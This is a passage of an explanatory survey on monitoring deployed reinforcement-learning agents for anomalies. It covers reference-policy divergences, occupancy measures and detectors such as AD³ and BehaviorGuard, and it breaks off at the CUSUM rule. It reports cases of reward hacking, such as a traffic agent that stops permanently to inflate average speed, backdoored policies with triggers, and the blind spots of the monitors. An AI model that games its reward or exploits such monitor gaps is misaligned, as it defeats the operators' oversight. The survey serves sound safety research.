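# Detecting anomalous behaviour in deployed agents when the environment is new

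## What does it mean to detect anomalous behaviour in a deployed agent?

Anomaly detection means identifying data that differ substantially from what is normal. Its older uses include detecting fraud, medical problems and production errors. It can also be applied to agents, which are programs that choose one action after another in an environment such as a game, a road or a factory floor. Once an agent is deployed, usually nobody checks each of its actions. A second program, the detector, can check the record of what the agent does and raise an alarm when that record stops resembling earlier, accepted behaviour.

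Most of the research concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Papers in this field use "anomaly detection" and "out-of-distribution detection" for much the same thing ("out of distribution" means unlike the agent's or the detector's training data). In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues attribute this confusion to definitions borrowed from supervised learning, where every example has a label. An agent's experience has no labels, so the borrowed distinctions don't quite fit.

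### An agent in a maze

In a simple example, an agent walks through mazes. A program draws a new maze for each run, puts the agent in it, and ends the run when the agent reaches the exit. The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the agent's square and the walls around it. The agent has four *actions*: go ahead, left, right or back. The *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state. In this example, training has produced a wall-follower. Wherever there is an opening on the left, it goes left with probability 0.97 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.01. A *trajectory* is the record of one run, written as an alternating sequence of states and actions. The *baseline* is a set of trajectories that somebody has accepted as normal.

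State, action, policy and trajectory are standard notions, and OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, an introductory course, defines them in nearly the same way. It also warns that people often write "state" when they strictly mean an observation, the part of the state that the agent can see. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview, uses a maze to explain why the difference matters. The agent may see only what is in front of it, and the same view (of a door, say) can occur in many places that call for different actions, so a good agent remembers some of the way it came. A detector that receives only the current view will then record different actions in seemingly identical situations, even when the agent is behaving normally.

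The maze program makes this a *procedurally generated* environment, meaning that an algorithm produces its levels, so each run can differ. Murphy models such a game as a process with a hidden setting, the context, which stays fixed for one run and determines how the world responds. In the maze, the context is the layout. Layouts vary without end, but they always consist of walls, corridors and an exit. Informally, an *open-ended* environment keeps producing new kinds of situation, such as locked doors, then flooded corridors, then other agents. A thousand recorded dry mazes are decent evidence about the next dry maze, but almost no evidence about the first flooded one.

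### Why an agent differs from a stream of images

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sequential decision-makers need separate treatment because an agent's last action affects its next state, whereas an image classifier's output does not affect the next image it receives. In their example, a shelf has changed position and the agent drives over it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the agent, so the agent's own action has turned a small anomaly into a large one. They also expect a mismatch between training and deployment to be normal for real systems, since training cannot recreate every possible situation. This is a problem for any detector that uses mismatch as its alarm signal.

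Much of the work that Müller and colleagues reviewed avoided these difficulties. Researchers added random noise to the observations or flipped the images vertically, then tested whether a detector responded. Müller and colleagues regard such tests as ordinary pattern recognition on data that comes from an agent.

The 2022 paper also describes a tension between training a good agent and monitoring one. Good training makes an agent ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task. A car trained only to drive between two places on a highway might ignore signs of a nearby forest fire, which a separate detector could report to the operator. This indifference is even riskier if the objective is wrong, because an agent can remain capable in a new environment while pursuing the wrong goal (goal misgeneralisation). The paper leaves open whether techniques that help agents generalise also make anomalies harder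 to detect.

### From recorded runs to an alarm

Most detectors follow much the same procedure. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) describes it for a simulated moon lander, and it also applies to the maze.

The first step is to freeze the agent and run it where nothing is wrong. Mittag and colleagues record thirty such runs of up to 500 steps each. For the wall-follower, that would mean running it through thirty mazes and logging every state and action.

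The next part is the score, a function that gives each step a number, higher for steps less like the recorded ones. A crude version averages the features of all recorded steps and measures how far a new step lies from that average, in units of the usual spread. Other versions learn to predict the next state and use the prediction error as the score. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on the agent's reward as a score, because often no person or system is available to compute it in deployment.

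The score needs a threshold, and setting it is called *calibration*. The threshold goes near the top of the range of scores from normal runs, preferably runs not used to fit the detector. Most of the detectors in the lander benchmark use a high percentile of the scores from clean runs. One detector uses the highest score on normal data held back from fitting, which is more conservative.

The detector then scores each step of the live run. In the simplest design, it raises an alarm as soon as one score passes the threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues prefer to accumulate scores over many steps, because a real fault, such as a smudge on a camera lens, produces a series of related errors that may each look minor. How to respond to an alarm is a separate design problem. A car can park at the side of the road, or a more cautious policy or a human can take over. Frequent false alarms are harmful because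 operators tire of them.

All of this presumes that the thirty recorded mazes resemble the mazes to come. Nothing in the procedure checks that.

None of these steps requires looking inside the agent, which is much of their appeal. An agent's network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, which have no labels to show an operator what the agent is trying to do. Operators often can't access the activations anyway. Müller and colleagues mention a robot manufacturer that keeps its network closed to protect its selling point. States and actions are available to anyone who can log them.

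"From outside" is a matter of degree, though. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measures how far the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer lie from their normal values. This requires access to the network but no understanding of it, because the method treats the activations as another set of features.

### Which part of a run belongs to the agent

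The probability of a whole run is a product: the chance of its starting state, times the chance of each action given the state, times the chance of each next state given the state and action. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log P(\tau \mid \pi) = \log \rho_0(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\tau$ is the trajectory, $T$ its number of steps, $\rho_0$ the distribution of starting states, $\pi$ the policy, and $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ the world's response to an action. Call the parts the start term, the action term and the world term. (Murphy includes a further factor for the reward, which a detector without access to rewards has to leave out.)

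The formula is widely used in training theory. To improve a policy, one calculates how the probability of a run changes with the policy's parameters. The start and world terms drop out of this derivative because they don't contain those parameters. *Policy Gradient with Second Order Momentum* (2025) gives a short proof. The same fact is useful for monitoring because it means that only the action term describes the agent.

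A detector can compute this sum with the baseline's probabilities and negate it, so that improbable runs score high. A high score has three possible causes. The agent may have changed, for instance through a faulty update. The world's rules may have changed, for instance if the floor has become slippery and the agent slides a square too far. Or the agent and the rules may be the same as before, but the agent has reached an unfamiliar place.

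This example uses invented figures to show how the terms behave. A run passes twenty junctions with an opening on the left. At each one, going left contributes ln 0.97, about −0.03, and any other choice contributes ln 0.01, about −4.6. The baseline also assigns probability 0.01 to any start, or any arrival at a square, that it has no record of. To keep the sums short, we treat everything else as certain.

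| Run | Start term | Action term | World term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known maze, nothing wrong | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Known maze, agent goes right at 5 of the 20 junctions | 0 | −23.5 | 0 | −23.5 |
| Known maze, slippery floor, 5 slides | 0 | −0.6 | −23.0 | −23.6 |
| New layout, same agent, 5 unfamiliar arrivals | −4.6 | −0.6 | −23.0 | −28.2 |

Judged by the sum alone, the faulty agent and the slippery floor look almost equally anomalous, and the harmless new maze looks the most anomalous. The separate terms are more useful. In the new maze, the agent starts in an unfamiliar place, and a step from a familiar square can lead to a wall layout that appears in no recorded run, so the start and world terms fall. The action term stays at −0.6 because the wall-follower's choice depends only on where the openings are, and it still goes left when there is an opening on the left.

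The action term can stay high in a new layout, but it can also drop although nobody has touched the agent. A policy that had memorised routes square by square, for example, might do almost anything there. A dirty camera could also lower the term, because a sound policy appears to make wrong turns if the log holds the true position while the agent acts on a corrupted view. In *OIL-AD*, which presents a detector that uses only observed states and actions, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) trace anomalous behaviour either to an anomalous intention or to an unexpected response from the world. In their example, most ships take the short route to an island while one strays. The straying ship's actions don't serve the normal goal, but they suggest bad weather as the explanation.

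The world term is also ambiguous, since it falls by the same amount for the slippery floor and for the new layout. Describing the state differently would help. A model that only predicts "a step into an open square moves the agent one square" would be unaffected by new layouts and would still detect the slides. But whoever chooses the description must know beforehand which variations are harmless, which is easy in a maze but may not be possible in an open-ended environment.

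The terms also become harder to separate over time. The faulty agent in the table happened to stay on squares that the baseline covers. A real one would soon leave them, and its world term would start to fall too. Mittag and colleagues make the general point that a policy helps generate its own future inputs. Early steps are therefore likely to be better evidence of where a problem began.

The usual definitions in this literature mostly leave out changes to the agent itself. Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish *sensory* anomalies, which alter what the agent observes, from *semantic* ones, which alter how the world responds to its actions, and both are changes outside the policy. Müller and colleagues define the task as telling whether the agent is acting in a familiar or an unfamiliar context. On a strict reading, a corrupted agent in a well-known maze would not count as anomalous, but a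 harmless new maze would, unless somebody had declared the maze generator's entire output normal.

### Measuring a detector

To evaluate a detector, testers introduce a fault at a known moment in some runs, leave others clean, and compare the detector's scores. The most common summary is the *AUROC*, the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if its alarm threshold is badly set.

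The *false alarm rate at a fixed detection rate* is closer to what an operator would experience. It is the share of normal steps that exceed the threshold when the threshold is set to catch, say, 95% of the anomalous steps. *Detection delay* is the number of steps between the start of the fault and the first alarm after it. Mittag and colleagues treat a fault that never triggers an alarm as if the alarm came at the last step of the run.

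For the AUROC, they also compare each step after the fault begins with the same-numbered step of a matching clean run, because some scores rise over time even when nothing is wrong. In their tests, the fault begins a third of the way in, so all the anomalous steps are late ones. Without the matching, a detector that responds only to elapsed time would get a high AUROC.

A false alarm rate also needs a unit, such as per step or per run. If a threshold flags 1% of normal steps and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of 500 normal steps is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Neighbouring steps tend to have similar scores, so the real share of runs with a false alarm would be lower, but still far above 1%.

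## How is an agent compared with a reference policy?

The probability of a run has three terms, and only the action term describes the agent. A detector can isolate that term if somebody supplies a *reference policy*, a second policy whose behaviour they already accept. It might be an earlier version of the agent, a hand-written controller, or a network trained to copy people. While the agent acts as usual, the detector also feeds each state the agent reaches into the reference policy and measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. In the maze, the reference policy makes no moves and only supplies its probabilities of going left, right, ahead or back from each square the agent reaches.

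### Measuring the gap at one step

Let $P$ be the watched agent's action probabilities in a state and $Q$ the reference's. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* (KL) is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

For each action, the logarithm measures how much more probable the action is for the agent than for the reference, and the sum averages this over the agent's actions. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats. KL changes if $P$ and $Q$ are swapped, and it is infinite if the agent ever takes an action that the reference gives probability zero.

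The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P, Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

It can't exceed ln 2, about 0.693 nats. The *Hellinger distance* compares square roots of probabilities. Textbooks often take a further square root at the end, but the detectors discussed below use the squared form, which runs from 0 to 1:

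$$H(P, Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

Suppose the agent chooses among three actions with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) and the reference policy uses (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The average of the two distributions is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Both halves of the Jensen-Shannon formula are equal here, so the divergence is 0.1 × ln 0.25 + 0.7 × ln 1.75, or about 0.253 nats. The Hellinger distance is about 0.271, and the KL divergence is about 1.17 nats.

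A run produces many such gaps, which the detector has to combine into one anomaly score. Suppose it samples 27 steps, and the agent matches the reference at 24 of them and shows the gap above at the other 3. The mean Hellinger distance is 3 × 0.271 / 27, or about 0.030, which could easily be lost among harmless variations. The range, meaning the largest gap minus the smallest, is 0.271, so it picks up a brief deviation that the mean dilutes. But if the agent had a gap of 0.271 at all 27 steps, the range would be zero, and a detector that used only the range would miss this constant deviation.

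### The Polynomaly benchmark

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) turned this comparison into a detection task called Polynomaly. The paper studied *reward hacking*, in which an agent does well on the reward its designers wrote down (the proxy) but badly on what they wanted (the true reward). In a traffic simulator, for example, the proxy was the average speed of all cars. An agent controlling a car on the on-ramp can raise that average by stopping permanently, because the highway traffic then never has to slow down for merging cars. Pan and colleagues found thresholds at which slightly more capable agents switched to such behaviour and the true reward fell sharply. They wanted a monitor that could detect the switch without access to the true reward.

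Polynomaly consists of five tasks in traffic and COVID-19 simulators, each with 10 to 23 trained policies. One of the authors labelled the policies acceptable or problematic according to their true reward relative to the others, and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. They chose a small or medium-sized network as the reference for each task because smaller networks had earned a reasonable true reward without reward hacking. The detector receives the reference and an unlabelled policy, runs the unlabelled one, and scores it by how much the two policies differ during the run.

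No detector did well on every task. The AUROC of the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence varied from 45.2%, slightly worse than guessing, to 88.9%. The low figure came from the COVID task, where the range of the Hellinger distance reached 88.1%. These two detectors differ in the measure and the aggregation, but the measures tend to rank gaps similarly, so the aggregation is the more likely explanation for the difference in AUROC.

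There is too little data to conclude that the range suits pandemic policies. The smallest task has ten policies, which yield at most 25 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so a single reversed pair changes the AUROC by at least four percentage points. An operator would also have to choose the aggregation before knowing what the fault looks like.

### From single steps to whole runs

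Adding up the gaps has a justification if the measure is KL. Let both policies act in the same world. The start term and the world term are then identical for both, and they cancel:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\pi \,\|\, P_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}\right]$$

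$$= \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

$P_\pi$ and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the two policies assign to whole runs. The KL divergence of $P_\pi$ from $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ equals the expected sum of the per-step KL divergences over the states that the watched agent visits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance don't add up this way.

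This cancellation is the best argument for using a reference policy in new environments. In the previous section's maze table, the harmless new layout had the worst score because its start and world terms fell. Here both policies face the same new layout, so those terms cancel and only the difference between the policies remains. However, the comparison is useful only if the reference policy's output in the new layout is meaningful.

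The detector also needs the watched agent's probabilities, but a closed product may reveal only the actions. An outsider can still compute $-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, which measures how improbable each observed action is under the reference. On average, this equals the KL divergence plus the entropy (randomness) of the agent's own choices, so even a perfect copy of the reference scores above zero if its choices are partly random.

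### Comparing where the agents spend their time

The average per-step difference between an agent's action probabilities and the reference policy's can be tiny even in a run that ends in disaster. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) give the example of a car on a cliff road in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization* (later retitled *Correlated Proxies*). The reference policy drives slowly and stays on the road. An agent that is slightly more likely to turn sharply right has almost the same action probabilities, but it eventually drives over the edge.

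An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. The reference swerves off the road with probability 0.0001 per step and the watched agent with probability 0.01. Each run lasts 300 steps, and a crashed car stays crashed. The Hellinger distance between the two policies is about 0.004 on the road and zero after the crash, when neither policy can do anything. Averaged over the run, it is about 0.0013, less than a twentieth of the mean in the 27-step example. But the watched agent spends about 68% of its time at the bottom of the cliff, compared with 1.5% for the reference.

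The *occupancy measure* of a policy records this second kind of fact. It is the share of time that the policy spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for a little less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, p_t(s,a)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1, and $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. Laidlaw and colleagues also use a version that counts only states.

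Their theoretical case rests on a simple bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $J$ is the normalised return (the discounted average reward), then for any reward function $R$

$$|J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}, R) - J(\pi, R)| \le \sum_{s,a} |\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,a)|$$

An operator who can't write down the true reward can still use this bound, because an agent that spends its time as the reference does can't do much worse than the reference. A similar bound exists for differences in action probabilities, but it carries an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a small difference at each step guarantees far less. Under both bounds, a large distance allows a large loss but doesn't imply one, since it may equally come from an improvement or from a difference that doesn't matter.

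Whole runs contain all the information in occupancy measures. Unlike a per-step average, occupancy measures count the consequences of an action for as long as they last. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the occupancy KL equals the discounted sum of per-step KL divergences in deterministic worlds where only one sequence of actions leads to each state, as when a language model writes text token by token. In a maze, many routes lead to the same square, so the two comparisons give different results.

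A realistic simulator has too many states to list, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the two policies' records apart. Training raises its output on state-action pairs from the watched policy and lowers it on pairs from the reference. Once it is well trained, its average output on the watched policy's data approximates the KL divergence between the occupancy measures. This method needs only logged states and actions, not the agent's action probabilities.

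In their gridworld example, a robot waters tomatoes, and a sprinkler square gives a high proxy reward for no useful work. A policy that moves to the sprinkler and stays there is closer to the reference than the desired policy is when they are compared by action probabilities. Comparing occupancy reverses the order, because the desired policy and the reference both spend most of their time watering.

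The paper is mainly about training agents that don't hack, but it includes a detection test, partly in simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. Laidlaw and colleagues cut their training runs into ten segments each and recorded whether the agent was hacking in that segment, meaning that it had a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than the reference. They then computed how well each divergence separated hacking from non-hacking segments:

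| Environment | AUROC, occupancy KL | AUROC, action KL |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato gridworld | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Traffic | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Blood glucose control | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Pandemic | 0.94 | 0.82 |

Occupancy comparison outperforms action comparison in every environment, though only slightly in traffic. The absolute scores are probably inflated. The segments came from all the training runs, including many in which a penalty kept the agent close to the reference, and such agents are easy to classify as normal. The agents also trained in the same simulators that supplied the reference data. Polynomaly's policies were not penalised for departing from a reference, which may partly explain why action comparison does so much better here than in 2022.

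An occupancy comparison needs runs of the reference policy in the same environment as the agent's, and these are hard to get when the environment is new. For a deployed robot, they require a simulator that can reproduce the level it is in. If the reference's runs come from other mazes, the discriminator can separate the records by their wall layouts without learning anything about the policies, so the novelty that cancelled out of the per-step comparison affects this one.

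The later theory has the same limit in a stricter form. The retitled version of the paper measures occupancy differences with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio $\mu_\pi / \mu_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$ over the watched policy's behaviour and subtracts 1. The ratio has no finite value at state-action pairs with zero occupancy under the reference, so the guarantee covers only policies that never enter them. If the state includes the layout of the maze, the guarantee doesn't cover a policy that enters a new layout. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) builds on the retitled paper's framework.

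### A reference policy in states it has never met

Per-step comparison doesn't require running the reference through the environment, but it does require the reference's output in every state the agent reaches. A policy network always produces an output, even in unfamiliar states. For example, a reference trained on dry mazes still returns four probabilities that add up to 1 when given a picture of a flooded corridor, with no indication that they are guesses. Laidlaw and colleagues note that policies learned from human data often act strangely outside the states people normally visit, so a single unusual action can take the agent to a state where the reference is no longer a meaningful standard.

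A reference policy can also make these guesses with extreme confidence. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied reference policies that networks had learned by copying expert demonstrations. For tasks with continuous actions, such a network outputs an average action and a spread around it. In a simulated task where a robotic hand opens a door, the spread was small near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero away from them, where it should have grown. It kept falling as training went on. This happens because the training objective rewards a good fit to the demonstrated states and doesn't constrain the network's output in any others, so the network uses its capacity to improve the fit.

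The effect on the score follows from the KL divergence between two bell curves, where the agent has average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, and the reference $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12$$

The reference's spread is squared in the denominator, so the score explodes as that spread shrinks. Take a car whose steering angle has a spread of 2 degrees (the numbers are again invented):

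| Reference's spread | KL if the average angles match | KL if they differ by 5° |
|---|---|---|
| 5°, in a familiar state | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.1°, in an unfamiliar state, falsely certain | 196.5 | 1,446.5 |
| 50°, in an unfamiliar state, properly uncertain | 2.72 | 2.72 |

False certainty makes the detector raise an alarm even when the agent's average steering matches the reference's exactly. The bounded measures don't become extremely large, but they also make a false alarm more likely. When the averages match, the Hellinger distance still rises from 0.17 in the familiar state to 0.68.

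Rudner and colleagues wanted to speed up training, and their remedy was a Gaussian process, a model whose predicted spread grows with distance from its data. In their analysis, imposing a minimum spread was not enough because the penalty would still pull the agent towards bad average actions. The Gaussian process worked well for training but has a drawback for monitoring. The score in the last row of the table is higher than in the familiar state, so it does indicate that the state is unfamiliar. But the score is the same to two decimals whether or not the agent agrees with the reference, so it no longer measures the agent's behaviour.

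A purely cosmetic change to the input can make a network's predictions unreliable. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses an agent's learned reward predictions to filter out training experiences likely to lead to hacking. One of its gridworlds has a shortcut that reduces reward when a supervisor is present. Increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only the input's appearance, but the reward predictions became very inaccurate and the filter caught hacking less consistently. Those networks predicted rewards rather than actions, but there is little reason to expect a reference policy of the same kind to be more robust.

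### Differences that are not faults

Even a reference policy with perfect knowledge of the level can disagree with a sound agent. For example, a room might have a pillar in the middle and the exit behind it, with equally long routes on either side. The wall-following reference goes left with probability 0.97, and the watched agent goes right with probability 0.97. The Hellinger distance at that junction is about 0.78 out of 1, even though the choice doesn't matter. Comparing occupancy doesn't help, because the two agents walk over different squares. Replacing the reference with one that goes each way with probability 0.49 reduces the distance to about 0.22. A coarser description of the state, such as the distance left to the exit, would make the two routes look the same, but it could also hide a fault that depends on the route.

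A better policy differs from the reference too, or it wouldn't be better. Opryshko and colleagues examined how serious this is for occupancy comparison. In each of four gridworlds they took a safe reference, a policy trained on the flawed reward, and an "oracle" trained on the true reward. They scored each policy by its flawed reward $J$ minus a weight $\lambda$ times $D$, its occupancy divergence from the reference, and looked for any weight that would put the oracle first. With subscripts for oracle, hacking policy and reference, and assuming that the hack earns more flawed reward than the oracle and lies further from the reference, the weight has to satisfy

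$$\frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O} < \lambda < \frac{J_O - J_{\mathrm{ref}}}{D_O}$$

The penalty for departing from the reference policy must be large enough to discourage reward hacking but small enough to allow real improvements. No penalty weight can do both if an improvement is as far from the reference as a hack with a higher reward.

Often no suitable weight existed. In a game about pushing rocks and diamonds, Opryshko and colleagues found none for any of ten training seeds, whichever divergence they used and however they converted the networks' values into action probabilities. In their tomato world, the best combination of these choices succeeded for three of ten seeds. Results were best in the supervisor world, where one way of choosing actions succeeded for all ten seeds and another for four or five.

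This evidence comes from training and applies only partly to monitoring. A monitor puts a threshold on the divergence alone, whereas some of these failures may arise because the hack earns so much reward, not because the oracle and the hack are equally far from the reference. The results still contrast sharply with the perfect AUROC in the tomato world of Laidlaw and colleagues. Their reference was a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions mixed in, so an improved policy would visit much the same places. Opryshko and colleagues took their reference from a version of the world without the hack, and policies from that version transferred only imperfectly to the full one. Distance from a reference is more informative when the reference is already close to ideal behaviour, but a team that has such a reference has less need of a new agent.

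A fair test of a detector therefore has to include agents that changed for the better. A forum post, *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, does this by comparing policies whose proxy and true scores both rise with policies whose proxy score rises while the true score falls. Polynomaly could not isolate this error, because its labels recorded only whether a policy did better or worse than the others, not whether it had improved on the reference. In deployment, somebody has to review each upgraded agent. If they accept it, they must either make it the new reference or, with less effort, use its first runs as the baseline.

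## How is an agent compared with its own past behaviour?

Often there is no reference policy, or nobody trusts the existing one where the agent now works. A record of the agent's own earlier runs is easier to get, and a plain log of actions is sometimes enough. This is a weaker standard, because a match shows only that the agent behaves as it did before, and somebody still has to decide whether the earlier behaviour was acceptable. The old runs also took place in old levels, so a difference may come from the level rather than the agent.

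### Which action follows which

An agent that plays the same game repeatedly tends to order its actions in similar ways. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces AD³ (Action Distribution Divergence Detector), which uses this regularity and is designed to detect an attacker who slightly alters the game's images so that the agent picks bad actions. AD³ uses only the sequence of actions, not the images.

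The agent first plays 12 normal games. AD³ counts how often one action follows another, which gives a table of conditional probabilities. The agent then plays 24 more normal games. AD³ builds a new table for each game, updating it at every step, and computes the KL divergence between this table and the learned one. The threshold is a high percentile of these divergences (in Pong, the maximum). In deployment, AD³ raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold persistently over a time window. It skips the first 400 steps of a Pong game because a table based on only a few actions is too erratic to compare.

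Tekgul and colleagues tested five attacks on three agents in each of three games. In Pong, AD³ detected every attack without a false alarm. In Freeway, it was perfect in 12 of the 15 combinations of attack and agent, but in the worst it missed half of the attacked games because the attack changed few of the agent's actions. Breakout was harder than Freeway because an attacked game could end after 112 steps, before the table had settled. For one Breakout agent, about three in ten alarms were false against most of the attacks. These figures probably overstate AD³'s accuracy somewhat, because the team searched for the best detector settings for each game and agent.

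The same paper notes that Atari games hardly differ from one episode to the next, and AD³ depends on this. Suppose that in mazes with long corridors, the wall-follower's next action after "ahead" is "ahead" again 80% of the time. In a maze with short corridors, the figure might be 50%, which gives a divergence of 0.223 nats for that row of the table. If a fault in a familiar maze instead makes the agent turn too often, so that the figure drops from 80% to 70%, the divergence is only 0.028 nats. The harmless change of maze scores about eight times as high as the fault, and AD³ can't correct for this because it has no information about corridors.

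### A profile of action probabilities

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, looked for *backdoors*, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Their detector needs the agent's action probabilities, not just its actions. At each step $t$ it computes a drift score:

$$\mathrm{BDS}_t = \frac12 \sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon}\right)^2$$

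Here $p_{t,k}$ is the probability the agent gives to action $k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and spread of that probability in clean runs, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. BehaviorGuard scores a whole run by combining the average drift score with the share of steps with unusual drift scores. The threshold is the 95th percentile of this combined score in clean runs.

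The AUROC was above 0.90 in all the Atari games that Yu and colleagues tried. Backdoored policies showed some drift even when no trigger was present. The backdoor spread the drift scores out in Breakout, but it made them abnormally uniform in a simulated sumo match, because a clean fighter varies its behaviour with its opponent's. Unusually regular behaviour can therefore also be a warning sign.

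The mean $\mu_k$ is taken over all situations in the clean runs, so the score depends on how often each situation occurs. Suppose the wall-follower meets only openings on the left, where it goes left with probability 0.97, and plain corridors, where it goes ahead with probability 0.97. If openings made up 20% of the steps in the clean runs, a step at an opening scores 4 and a corridor step scores 0.25, for an average of 1. In a new maze where openings make up 40% of the steps, the average rises to 1.75 even though the policy is the same.

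BehaviorGuard also stores the most common action at each timestep of the clean runs, which it uses to correct the agent and not to detect anomalies. Once the drift score has exceeded its threshold for five steps in a row, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's action with the stored one half of the time. Yu and colleagues have to assume that the stored actions stay valid "under similar environment configurations", because BehaviorGuard looks them up by step number and not by state. In a game that always starts the same way, the agent may be in roughly the same position at step 40 each time. In generated mazes, the agent could be at a junction at step 40 in one layout and at a dead end in the next, so a false alarm would make a sound agent take actions chosen for other mazes. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that new opponents or an updated policy may require recalibration.

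### A past that fits in one number

A small device may not have enough memory to log its runs. *Learning Retrospective Knowledge with Reverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Veeriah and Whiteson, 2020) gives the example of a tiny drone that flies by itself for weeks while its owner is away. The returning owner wants to know whether the drone's battery level is normal for the place where it was found.

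An ordinary value function predicts how much reward an agent will collect from a state onwards. Zhang and colleagues turn this around. Their *reverse value function* gives the amount that an agent should already have accumulated by the time it reaches a state. The drone keeps a running total:

$$\bar G_t = R_t + \gamma(S_{t-1})\,\bar G_{t-1}$$

$R_t$ is the battery charge used in the latest move. The factor $\gamma$ is 0 if the drone has just left the charging station and 1 otherwise, so the total restarts after each charge. The drone overwrites the old total at every step, so its memory use never grows.

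In the example, the drone moves around a ring of four stops with the charger at stop 4. A clockwise move uses 2% of the battery and a counterclockwise move uses 1%. A drone that flies counterclockwise from the charger has used 1% when it reaches stop 3 and 3% when it reaches stop 1. If a navigation fault makes it fly clockwise instead, it has used 6% at stop 3 and 2% at stop 1. The fault changes the total by five percentage points at stop 3 but only one at stop 1, so an owner who checks a single total at the wrong stop can miss it.

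Zhang and colleagues simulated such faults. They learned the distribution of totals at each stop from data on a drone that moved at random, correcting for the difference between its policy and the intended one. They then ran the intended policy, which chose clockwise moves 10% of the time, for 20,000 steps. After 10,000 steps, either the share of clockwise moves rose to 90%, or half of the steps began to use an extra 2% of the battery. The detector's score rose after each fault. This score was the probability, under the learned distribution, that a total would differ from the observed one by more than one percentage point.

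A second test, with a simulated robot arm, went less well. The arm's totals varied widely, so any particular value was improbable and the scores were high (above 0.8). Zhang and colleagues concede that this makes false alarms more likely, and that simple heuristics would do better than their method in both tests. They present the method as a proof of concept.

The theory behind the method also assumes that the agent keeps returning to the same states, which is reasonable for a drone on a fixed circuit. If the drone moved to a new building with different distances between stops, the learned totals would be wrong. In an open-ended environment, an agent may never revisit the same states often enough for the method to learn new totals.

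### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative-sum rule, or *CUSUM*, is a standard way to accumulate scores that are each too low to pass the threshold. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Let $x_t$ be the score at step $t$, measured in standard deviations above its normal mean. Starting from $S_0 = 0$, the rule is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

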